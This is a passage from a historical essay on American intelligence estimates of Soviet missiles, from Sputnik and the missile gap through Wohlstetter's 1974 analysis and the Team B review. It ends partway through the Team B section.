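Eisenhower's advisers tried to limit that inference. In a press release prepared on 5 October, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, the CIA director's brother, said the launch had considerable technical and scientific importance but that nobody should exaggerate it (Dulles, 1957, *Draft Statements on the Soviet satellite*). On 8 October, Quarles said the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing freedom of space, according to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*. No government had protested as Sputnik passed overhead. Eisenhower responded by asking about a reconnaissance satellite.

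At his press conference the next day, a reporter asked what the country was going to do about the Soviet satellite and the claimed missile. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, began by calling the two "related only indirectly". He said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". This was too reassuring, since the missile's rocket had launched the satellite. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, later recalled that Eisenhower had cared most about what Sputnik revealed of the Soviet ability to launch a long-range missile attack. Eisenhower had worried about that for years, but he could not publicly explain why he thought the danger manageable without discussing secret American programmes and the U-2.

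In Congress, reactions depended partly on whether the CIA had briefed the member. Senator Richard Russell, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told a journalist that the agency had kept senior members fully informed. William Minshall, a Republican congressman from Ohio who had probably not been briefed, accused it of being "asleep at the switch". Sputnik also gave Democrats a chance to attack a popular president. Stuart Symington, who had led the airpower hearings of 1956, asked for a special session and an end to the ceiling on defence spending. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, mocked the promise of a better American satellite by suggesting it might have chrome trim and automatic windscreen wipers. In late November he opened hearings on satellites and missiles, which ran into January.

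The press treated the launch as an intelligence failure. Newspapers reported that Herbert Scoville, the CIA's chief scientific analyst, had said hours before the launch that an announcement would not surprise him, and one columnist mocked his "foresight". By 11 October CIA officials were discussing how to answer such criticism. Journalists had the Soviet announcements, though not the classified forecasts.

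American efforts to catch up made matters worse. The Navy invited reporters to Vanguard's first attempt at orbit, then postponed it on 4 December. The next day, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), the secretary of state pleaded for no more advance announcements. The minutes also state that the delay had made the United States "the laughing-stock of the whole Free World". On 6 December the rocket lost thrust just after lift-off, fell back and exploded.

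### Whether the public panicked

Ryan and Keeley write that "Americans panicked", but their evidence comes mainly from newspapers and politicians, and the polls are less dramatic. Early in 1957, a University of Michigan survey found that about half of American adults had heard nothing of any plan to launch satellites, which helps explain how a well-advertised event could surprise them. Days after the launch, Gallup questioned people in Washington and Chicago. About half called Sputnik a serious blow to American prestige, yet about six in ten expected the United States to make the next great scientific advance. The Gallup poll covered only two cities, but its results don't suggest general despair.

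Eisenhower's ratings are weak evidence of panic too, because most of their decline through October 1957 came before Sputnik. Gallup's approval figure fell from about 79 percent at the end of 1956 to about 59 percent in September 1957, then to 57 percent in October. It fell further in early 1958, when a recession had also begun. Arms Control Wonk nevertheless states that his popularity "plummeted" after his calm response to Sputnik.

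Some historians have therefore questioned the legend. Kim McQuaid, in *Sputnik Reconsidered* (2007), argues that elites were more alarmed than ordinary people. Yanek Mieczkowski's *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013) describes a good deal of public curiosity at first, and gives politicians and journalists much of the responsibility for the later sense of crisis. The timing fits this view, since the much heavier Sputnik 2, the Vanguard explosion and Johnson's hearings all came a month or more after the first launch. But the polls don't measure how strongly people felt, and a fairly small number of alarmed people could still change the budget.

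### The Gaither report and the new agencies

A secret report added to the pressure. In the spring of 1957 Eisenhower had asked a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired the board of the Ford Foundation, to study whether the country should build shelters against nuclear attack. The members widened their study to all of American defence and presented *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* to the National Security Council on 7 November, four days after Sputnik 2. They warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to launch an ICBM attack that American bombers, unprotected on their bases, could not survive. They proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, around half of it on fallout shelters, at a time when annual defence spending was about $40 billion.

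Eisenhower rejected most of the programme, including the shelters, but accepted some measures to disperse the bombers and get them airborne faster. In December the *Washington Post* published an account of the report. The committee had begun work before Sputnik and relied on already thin intelligence about Soviet missiles, so its conclusions did not independently confirm what the satellite seemed to mean, though readers could easily think they did.

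The government created two agencies the following year. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958 to run advanced projects, at first mostly in space and missile defence. Its initial appropriation is usually given as $520 million. On 29 July Eisenhower signed the act creating the civilian National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). NASA opened on 1 October with about 8,000 staff and a budget of about $100 million, both largely inherited from an older aeronautics committee.

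The National Defense Education Act followed on 2 September. It authorised roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, presents both the space act and the education act as results of the concern over Sputnik in its entry for the *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957), but this is only partly right for the education act. Officials and members of Congress had been working on student aid before the launch, and earlier bills for federal aid to schools had failed in disputes over segregation, religious schools and federal control. Sputnik let supporters present education aid as a defence measure, which made it harder to vote against.

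Later politicians used the phrase "Sputnik moment" hopefully, to mean a rival's achievement that shocks a country into investing in itself. It became common in American politics only long after 1957. Energy Secretary Steven Chu applied it to Chinese progress in clean energy in November 2010. Two months later, President Barack Obama called for investment in his State of the Union address, describing the time as "our generation's Sputnik moment." Commentators used it again for DeepSeek in January 2025.

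The lesson is partly sound. The education act paid for training that would have been useful whatever the Soviets were doing. ARPA lost most of its space work to NASA within about two years, turned to other research, and later funded the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. Since ARPA wasn't founded to build such a network, the ARPANET is poor evidence that governments spend money well when alarmed, but better evidence that flexible research money can produce useful results after the alarm has passed.

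The alarm was partly justified. After Sputnik, a panel of missile experts told the CIA that the United States was two to three years behind the Soviet Union in experience with ballistic missiles. People who wanted more money for rocketry were responding to a real Soviet lead. The errors were in treating that lead as proof that Soviet science as a whole was superior, or that a Soviet missile force was about to enter service.

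The second error had its own consequences. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) lists Sputnik among the influences on the analysts who estimated Soviet missile strength. In March 1957, they expected the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. By December, in CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), they had moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959 and added a forecast of how quickly the force could grow.

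## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The missile gap was the American belief, from about 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in ICBMs. It followed directly on the bomber gap. The CIA and other U.S. intelligence agencies cut their forecast of Soviet bombers in November 1957 and issued their first large missile forecast a month later. They judged that the Soviet ICBM program might already be on a "crash" basis, with priority over nearly everything else. They expected an initial Soviet force of up to ten prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs about one year after that initial force and 500 two or at most three years after it. A CIA briefing text, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, puts the date for 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The gap was the difference between the forecast for Soviet ICBMs and the American plan to have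 24 Atlas ICBMs by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers, according to the later count that Parkinson and Potter give.

The agencies had chosen the figure of 500 "arbitrarily" to define a substantial force, and wrote only that the Soviets could reach it. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that Air Force intelligence took its old forecast of 500 bombers and essentially changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs". The matching numbers are suggestive but don't prove this. Kaplan is more convincing on the broader point that when the bombers failed to appear, analysts still believed Soviet leaders wanted a large force that could strike the United States, and concluded that missiles would provide it.

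The direct evidence of a Soviet ICBM in December 1957 was four launches from Tyuratam, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence director thought the other two had also been mainly satellite tests, and that the real ICBM test programme had not begun. But the Soviets had fired at least 300 short- and medium-range ballistic missiles from Kapustin Yar since mid-1953, including 22 in August 1957. This experience gave analysts some reason to expect fast progress with the ICBM.

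### From test flights to launchers

The Americans could observe Soviet missile tests much better than factories or launch sites. They could observe both Soviet test ranges with a radar in Turkey, and they used other equipment to pick up telemetry, the radio measurements that a missile transmits in flight. From these signals CIA scientists estimated a missile's size, weight, range and accuracy. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, the head of the CIA's estimating office, drafted a briefing note that survives in the CIA history of the missile gap. He was confident that the agencies had detected virtually all successful ICBM launches, but he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the weapon was too important to leave them out.

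Analysts relied on a series of assumptions to estimate from tests how many missiles the Soviets would have. They used the progress of testing to judge when the first missiles would be ready, and settled on 1 January 1960 "for planning purposes". They then assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy the missile they were testing, which the Americans called the SS-6. The same rocket had launched Sputnik.

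Analysts next needed a rate of production. The February 1960 estimate based its low figures on the output of one factory and its high figures on two. Analysts had not identified the factory with certainty, and CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) still listed Kuybyshev only as the most likely city. They calculated that one large, efficient plant could have produced 200 to 300 missiles by then.

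A missile cannot be fired without a launcher, which includes the pad and the equipment for fuelling, checking and guiding the missile. From 1960 the agencies made launchers their main measure, because launchers took more work to build than missiles and determined how many missiles the Soviets could fire at once. The agencies thought a group of launchers would take 18 to 24 months to prepare.

Analysts also asked how many missiles Soviet planners would want. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) calculated that crippling the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers, would take 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961. Such calculations depend heavily on how accurate and reliable each missile is, and six months later the agencies admitted that the results were "too various to provide a reliable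 basis" for judging Soviet goals.

Of these steps, only the judgement about testing was based on good observations. The assumption about the SS-6 mattered most, because if the Soviets did not want many SS-6s, how many their factories could produce made no difference.

### Too few tests for a crash programme

By the summer of 1958 the Americans had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Colonel Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that there had been many more and that CIA staff were hiding them. Symington took him to see Allen Dulles on 6 August. According to Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird, an interagency committee investigated and found nothing to support the claim. Lanphier's sources may have counted tests of medium-range missiles as well.

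Lanphier's company, Convair, stood to gain from a large Soviet missile force, but he had noticed a real contradiction between the count of six Soviet tests and the forecast that the country would soon have 100 ICBMs deployed. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could call it reliable. Lanphier concluded that the count of tests must be wrong, but the mistake was in the forecast of 100 ICBMs.

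Dulles also consulted the Hyland panel, a group of outside missile experts that included Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. In November 1958 the panel knew of ten Soviet ICBM tests and expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. When it met again on 24 August 1959, the Soviets had carried out only 15 more. According to Parkinson and Potter, this shortfall was the main reason the panel now called the Soviet pace "deliberate" and dropped the idea of a crash programme.

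Testing continued at a moderate rate. A later update, CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate*, counted 25 firings to 3,500 nautical miles or more, seven of them since early November 1959, and again described the programme as orderly. That total excludes shorter flights, so its match with the panel's earlier count of 25 doesn't mean that testing had stopped.

The slow pace was good evidence against a crash programme, but the panel in effect accepted only a slower timetable towards a force of almost the same size. It expected ten deployed ICBMs in the near term and thought the Soviets could still have 400 to 500 by late 1962. It did not doubt that they would deploy the SS-6, because testing of that missile continued and the panel saw no sign of a newer one.

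### The forecast and the outcome

The February 1960 estimate adopted the panel's view of the pace of the Soviet programme. The CIA wrote that it was "not a crash program" but would provide a substantial force at an early date. The agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961. The Army and Navy favoured about 140, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards 200. All of them thought more than 200 unlikely. The Air Force dissented mainly about later years.

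| Date | Launchers later found to have existed | Air Force projection, February 1960 | Agencies' projection, February 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Parkinson and Potter took the later count from analysis of the whole Soviet programme during the 1960s. The agencies' projection was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 and four to five times too high for mid-1963. The Air Force's projection for mid-1963 was seven times too high. The ratio improved because the Soviets eventually began to deploy ICBMs, but the agencies' forecast was off by more missiles in 1963 than in 1961.

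Every agency made this error. Kaplan says the Army and Navy gave much lower figures in the February 1960 estimate, including only 50 missiles by mid-1961, but the estimate itself lists their figure as about 140. He may have confused it with the next estimate, in August, when the two services lowered their figure to about 50.

The forecast failed because the Soviets deployed very few SS-6s. The missile weighed about 500,000 pounds, roughly twice as much as an Atlas. Crews could not keep it fueled and ready to fire for long because its propellant was extremely cold. It also depended on railways and needed a lot of equipment at each site. These were serious faults in a weapon but mattered less in a space rocket, which can have a fixed launch pad and a long countdown.

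By September 1961, according to CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a small force of SS-6s and keep developing a better missile. They inferred this partly from the SS-6's drawbacks and the appearance of new models. If the date is right, the Soviets made the decision more than a year before the agencies forecast up to 200 launchers.

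The slow testing in 1959 was consistent with that decision, but also with careful preparation for a large deployment. The Hyland panel had been asked to consider whether the Soviets were favouring space flight over the ICBM, or already testing a second type of ICBM. It considered the right alternatives but had little evidence for either.

### Khrushchev's claim of mass production

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He was then pressing Western governments over Berlin and had set a six-month deadline for a German peace treaty. A weapon that could hit any American city would make it riskier for them to resist.

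CIA analysts spent months studying the Soviet claim that mass production of missiles had begun. In June 1959 Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the work on Soviet missiles in the CIA's research office, accepted it as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter. They had some reason to believe it. Soviet announcements about the August 1957 ICBM test and the satellites had been true, and in December 1957 the intelligence agencies had noted that such claims usually reflected something the Soviets had done or were sure they could do.

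Khrushchev's words were also vague. A government can organise mass production without having made many missiles, and he gave no number that anyone could check. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, from August 1960, most of the agencies still thought series production had probably begun in early 1959, though they had no direct evidence of the rate. The Army objected that nothing showed the Soviets had built more ICBMs than they needed for testing. The later count of four launchers fit the Army's view better.

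The agencies made their highest forecast in December 1957, more than a year before this speech, so the boasts were probably not the main cause of the overestimate. But the claim of mass production seemed to confirm what analysts already expected, and made it harder for them to treat the lack of launch sites as a sign that few missiles existed.

### The search for launch sites

In 1959 Neil McElroy, then secretary of defence, told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 Congress noticed that the forecasts had fallen. McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. The December 1957 forecast had indeed described what was possible, while the new estimate described the probable programme. But this was an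 awkward defence, because the agencies knew even less about Soviet intentions than about Soviet factories.

Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles to a joint committee hearing on 29 January to explain why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that analysts also had more evidence, and showed that 15 of the 21 successful long-range ICBM firings had taken place in 1959. The committee's lawyer questioned him until late afternoon. Angry at his treatment, Dulles ordered a review of everything the agencies knew about ICBM deployment.

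Inlow reported to him in February that they had not identified any launch sites outside the test range. He added that since mid-1959 only five or six analysts in his office had worked full-time on the deployment of all Soviet missiles. The Air Force believed it knew of many ICBM sites but had not shared its long list of suspected sites with the interagency missile committee. The committee's chairman, Air Force colonel Earl McFarland, had to ask his own service for the evidence in writing.

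A working group finished its examination of about 95 suspected sites by 4 April 1960, as Parkinson and Potter describe. It sorted them as follows:

- It confirmed one site, the test range at Tyuratam.
- It classed no site as probable.
- It classed four as possible: Kapustin Yar, Plesetsk, Polyarnyy Ural and Ust'-Ukhta.
- It could not decide about twelve others.
- It judged the rest, nearly 80, doubtful or negative.

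The group had good reason to keep Plesetsk on the list, because the Soviets were building SS-6 launchers there. At Polyarnyy Ural they had apparently begun some construction and abandoned it in 1959.

The review didn't settle how many sites the Soviets had, because American photographs covered only part of the country. Proctor and Inlow argued separately against a very large programme. After asking American missile contractors what deployment involved, they calculated that 500 ICBMs on the forecast schedule would require many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000. Work on that scale would be hard to hide, and analysts saw no trace of it.

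The CIA put about 30 analysts into a special task force under Proctor in April 1960. The task force soon lost its best source, U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower had already halted the flights for 16 months during the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. They ended permanently after the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960. His planned route included Plesetsk and another suspected site, Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter believe that he would have identified launchers at both places and a second type of ICBM at Yur'ya, which could have undermined the assumption about the SS-6 a year before other evidence did.

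### Two hundred, four hundred or seven hundred

On 1 August 1960 the agencies issued a new estimate, with 36 dissenting footnotes. They could not agree on a forecast, so they described three possible Soviet programmes. Dulles chose the one that would produce 400 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200. The State Department and the Joint Staff expected something between 400 and 700. The actual number was 91, less than half the lowest figure.

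The Air Force's estimate was the furthest from the truth, but the service had reasons for it beyond wanting money. The Americans had only partial coverage of the areas most suitable for ICBMs, and the Soviets worked hard to conceal their programme, so the Air Force's intelligence chief thought the agencies should expect to find only a small part of it. He also argued that the Soviets were training troops and building launch sites while testing continued, which would let them deploy missiles quickly. The other agencies agreed that Soviet industry could produce the force he predicted.

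He disagreed with the majority most about Soviet intentions. They thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if war seemed unavoidable. In the February 1960 estimate he replied that cautious Soviet planners would doubt their own calculations, and might fear that the Americans would destroy their missiles first. If they also meant to use the missiles for political pressure, they would have to consider a desperate Western response. He concluded that they would want clear military superiority, not just a force that was sufficient by their own calculations.

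This argument was coherent, and nobody could refute it with the evidence available in 1960, but it was weaker as a way of estimating numbers. By June 1961 the Air Force claimed reasonably good evidence of 10 to 15 groups of operational launchers in at least six areas, and listed about 20 more areas as possible. In its statement in the CIA estimate, it conceded that some of these might be mistakes, but added that others would "undoubtedly" replace them. By that reasoning, finding no missiles at a particular place could never lower the total.

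The Army made the strongest criticism in August 1960, in a footnote to the CIA estimate. It called much of the evidence "negative indications" and warned that rejecting such evidence as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". In June 1961 the Army and Navy argued more specifically that the SS-6 was so large that its launchers would be major construction projects. They added that the Soviets normally built a trial launch site at the test range before or during construction elsewhere, and that no such site had appeared there until 1960. They therefore estimated "a few" operational launchers in mid-1961, while the majority estimated 50 to 100.

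As with the bombers, each service's view suited its budget. Kaplan adds that other analysts distrusted naval intelligence because its head had long refused to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. But the Army and Navy were closest to the truth about ICBMs, so colleagues who dismissed their figures because of their source missed a good argument.

In June 1961 the State Department suggested that estimates give both the most probable Soviet force and the largest one the evidence allowed. It put the probable range at 75 to 125 launchers and the maximum at 200. Both were much too high, but separate figures would at least have let a president distinguish the forecast from the worst case.

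### The 1960 election

Few people outside the government knew how thin the evidence was. Symington and other Democrats heard mainly the Air Force's estimates. So did strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. In their studies, the strategists assumed attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet ICBMs, which they thought cautious because they had read forecasts of 500. One of them, Albert Wohlstetter, argued in an influential January 1959 article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", that a surprise attack might destroy most of SAC's bombers on the ground. He said that comparing missile totals missed the point, but Kaplan notes that his argument relied on the same high estimates of Soviet strength.

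Senator John F. Kennedy had warned of a missile gap since 1958, and as the Democratic candidate against Vice President Richard Nixon in 1960, he accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind. Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because he remembered the bomber gap. When the predicted Soviet bombers never appeared, he had asked his aide Andrew Goodpaster to find out why, and learned that the forecasts had depended heavily on assumptions about factories. But he could not publish the intelligence on missiles, and it would not have proved his case, because the official estimate in August 1960 still ranged from 200 to 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963.

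This makes it hard to argue that Kennedy invented the gap. Howard Stoertz, an analyst who reviewed the episode in 1968, wrote in the CIA history that the estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it. The agencies did not publish their figures or compare them with American plans, but the administration's critics and defenders both used the figures in public. Stoertz also notes that the forecast for mid-1961 was substantially unchanged at the time of the election. Kennedy won by less than 0.2 percent of the popular vote. Almost any issue could have mattered in an election that close, so the narrow margin is not evidence that the missile gap decided the result.

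On 6 February 1961 Kennedy's secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap. Two days later Kennedy said it was too early to judge. McNamara was right, but the agencies had not yet agreed on evidence that would support him. On 14 February Kent wrote in his draft briefing, "The unpleasant fact is that we do not know precisely how many ICBMs" the Soviets had.

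### New missiles, an agent and satellites

Three kinds of evidence corrected the estimate during 1961. They were useful together because they answered different questions.

The earliest sign that the Soviets had an alternative to the SS-6 came from the Tyuratam test range, where a missile exploded on 24 October 1960 and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, and many others. Moscow Radio blamed an air crash. American analysts noticed unusual flights into the area and a three-month halt in launches, and gradually worked out what had happened. Launches on 2 February and 3 March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were testing a new ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-7. A launch on 9 April revealed another, the SS-8. The SS-7 was smaller than the SS-6, used fuel that crews could store in the missile and needed far less equipment, so the Soviets had a good reason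 to wait for it.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, supplied evidence about what Soviet leaders knew. He first met his British and American handlers in April 1961. In a report of 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a huge ICBM force when the real one was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because they were putting enormous effort into them. Parkinson and Potter think his word alone could not have ended belief in the gap. Three weeks after his report, the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961.

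The Corona satellite photographed the ground and dropped its film back to Earth in a capsule, which let interpreters look for the launchers themselves. Its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union, returned in August 1960, covered more territory than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird, but they were less sharp than the U-2's and did not show ICBM deployment. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk. The photographs then improved, and in June and July 1961 they revealed two ICBM complexes.

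By September interpreters also knew that launch sites in the field closely resembled installations at the test ranges, so they had a better idea of what to look for. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and listed five confirmed or possible complexes. They had not previously suspected two of these, at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, which were probably real. Many places that they had suspected contained no ICBMs.

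The Hyland panel met again in early September and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launching pads. In the CIA estimate of 21 September 1961, the agencies agreed that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers that could fire ICBMs at the United States. The agencies expected little increase for some months. The lower figure allowed for a few launchers at Tyuratam and one other complex, while the higher one allowed for a few sites that the satellites had missed.

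Even ten was more than the four in the later count. But the agencies were now close enough to that count to forecast well, as their successive predictions for mid-1963 show.

| Estimate | CIA director or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | no dissent |
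| Launchers later found to have existed | 91 | | |

The Air Force still dissented in September. It argued that the SS-6 had performed well and been available early, so the Soviets must have deployed a substantial number and would keep deploying them until the new missiles were ready. It put the force in mid-1961 at about 50 launchers, less than half of what it had claimed in June. Four days after the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the idea of a missile gap, reported in the *Washington Post* that the maximum was now "well under 50 ICBMs".

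The same evidence supported the agencies' estimate of medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In February 1960 they had forecast that by mid-1961 the Soviet Union would have 250 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. In September 1961 they estimated 250 to 300, and this time they had photographs of about 50 fixed sites, with about 200 pads, from the Baltic to southern Ukraine.

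Analysts had more evidence about the Soviet missiles that could reach Western Europe than about the longer-range ones. The Soviets had tested the shorter-range missiles in large numbers for years, and the agencies had seen missiles, equipment and shipments of liquid oxygen near the Soviet borders. The Soviets also deployed the missiles they tested, as analysts had assumed they would. The agencies estimated the number of missiles correctly, but they expected mobile units, and photographs showed that most or all of the missiles used fixed sites. Khrushchev's claims of new striking power had some substance for Western Europe, even though he had very few missiles that could reach the United States.

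## Soviet weapons and computing, 1962–1985: estimates too low, then too high

By late 1961 the American agencies could count Soviet ICBM launchers almost correctly, but they had to forecast how many more the Soviet Union would build. Official forecasts were too low for most of the next decade and mostly too high from the mid-1970s. In the same years Americans also overrated a Soviet fighter and Soviet plans for computers, because they drew broad conclusions from accurate but narrow evidence.

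### Ten years of low missile forecasts

In March 1963 the agencies wrote an estimate that the State Department later published as *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963). They estimated that the Soviets had 80 to 85 ICBM launchers at the end of 1962 and expected them to have 250 to 325 by mid-1964 and "some hundreds" by 1967. They did not think Soviet leaders would accept strategic inferiority, but saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the number of American missiles. They expected the Soviets to compensate with well-protected missiles, some very large warheads, and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, and thought ABM defence might become the largest new Soviet military programme.

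The forecast for 1964 was too high, since the Soviets had only about 200 ICBMs in 1964–65. The force then grew from 340 launchers in October 1966 to 720 a year later. In 1972 the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze ICBM launchers at 1,618 for the Soviets, including those under construction, and 1,054 for the Americans. The agencies had been right about "some hundreds" in 1967, but wrong to think the Soviets would stop short of the American number.

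Satellites could photograph missile silos under construction. A silo took about a year and a half to finish, so analysts could forecast that far ahead with some confidence. Beyond that, they needed a theory of when the Soviets would stop building silos. According to *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft review by the CIA director's staff, analysts considered how long each programme had already run, how old its missiles were, what the Soviets were testing and what else needed money. These were sensible reasons to expect a slowdown, but the review found that analysts could not check the theory because they had almost no data on the limits of the Soviet arms industry.

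### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

Many critics of American defence policy believed that officials regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race. Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who had warned in 1959 that American bombers were vulnerable, tested this belief in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared 51 newly declassified predictions from the defence secretaries' annual statements with later official counts of Soviet forces, up to mid-1972. He left out short-term forecasts that mainly covered launchers already under construction.

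Each prediction gave a low and a high figure. The actual number exceeded the middle of the range in 49 of the 51 cases and the high figure in 42.

| Soviet weapon | Number of predictions | Middle forecast as average share of actual | High forecast as average share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 84% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 98% |
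| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 87% |

These averages understate the error, because each forecast included launchers that analysts could already see. Suppose 700 launchers existed or were under construction, the secretary predicted 900, and the total turned out to be 1,300. He would have predicted 69 percent of the total but only a third of the increase. Wohlstetter compared the predicted and actual increases in roughly this way, allowing seven months for information to reach the forecasters. On that measure, the middle forecasts came to 33 percent of the actual increase in ICBMs and 47 percent of the increase in submarine-launched missiles.

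He thought officials had overcorrected after the missile gap. They had also assumed that Soviet leaders, like many people in Washington, believed enough missiles to destroy some American cities would suffice. Whenever the Soviets paused construction of one type of missile, perhaps because of winter weather or because a new model was nearly ready, commentators took the pause as a sign that the build-up was ending. In January 1968, after the force had doubled in a year, the Pentagon still predicted that its growth would slow.

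The 51 predictions are not independent, because officials were forecasting the same build-up year after year. A single mistaken belief about when the build-up would end could have produced all 11 low ICBM forecasts. But the comparison shows that officials kept this belief through several years of contrary evidence.

### What the launcher counts left out

In replies that *Foreign Policy* printed alongside Wohlstetter's second article, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974), Morton Halperin, a former defence official, and Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, said that no serious analyst believed in "invariable" overestimation. Instead, they said, Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could make a major technical advance, then too quick to assume that they could mass-produce it, and finally surprised by how long production continued. In their view, Wohlstetter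 had documented only the last of these errors.

They also accused him of "selective analysis" for counting missiles while ignoring their quality. In 1970 Defence Secretary Melvin Laird said that a determined Soviet effort could produce a missile with several separately aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, by mid-1971. The Soviets first deployed one in 1974. Halperin and Stone added that the government had declassified the figures on missiles and bombers but not the parts of the same statements that covered other aspects of Soviet forces. They had asked for the rest.

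Missile defence was the clearest overestimate. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, recalled that officials had expected about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones with a clear role in missile defence. But the United States had developed multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) partly to overwhelm the expected interceptors, and Nitze thought this had persuaded the Soviets not to build the defences. If he was right, the forecast could have been reasonable at the time and proved wrong because the Americans acted on it. However, he was writing from memory and cited no Soviet evidence about the decision.

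An article in The New York Review of Books disputes Wohlstetter's view, claiming that the Soviet threat seldom exceeded the official worst case. That is wrong for the number of missiles and bombers in these 51 predictions. In the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Gregory Jones, who prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, defends them as neutral evidence. Paul S. Warnke, the grandson of one of Wohlstetter's early critics, replies that Wohlstetter cherry-picked the data to promote an arms build-up. Whatever Wohlstetter's motives, his launcher numbers and his critics' examples both stand. In the 1960s American officials underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build and overestimated how soon they would have MIRVs and extensive defences.

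### Team B and Soviet intentions

The 1972 agreement made launchers much easier to forecast. Attention shifted to the warheads they carried, and to why the Soviets had built so many. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the official estimates had been too optimistic. In August 1975 its chairman proposed that a rival team examine the same secret data. The CIA director, William Colby, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

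There were three outside teams, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Two studied technical questions, and the committee found their exchanges with government analysts constructive. "Team B" usually means the third, which studied Soviet objectives under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members included the former defence intelligence chief Daniel Graham, and its advisers included Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, then an official at the arms control agency.

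The CIA later released the team's report as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). In it, the members acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. The team had at most twelve weeks. Its main criticism was that CIA analysts were mirror-imaging. It argued that they concentrated on "hard" data, such as photographs and intercepted signals, and then interpreted them using American ideas. In the team's view, since most Americans thought nobody could win a nuclear war, the analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought so too and wanted only to deter an attack.

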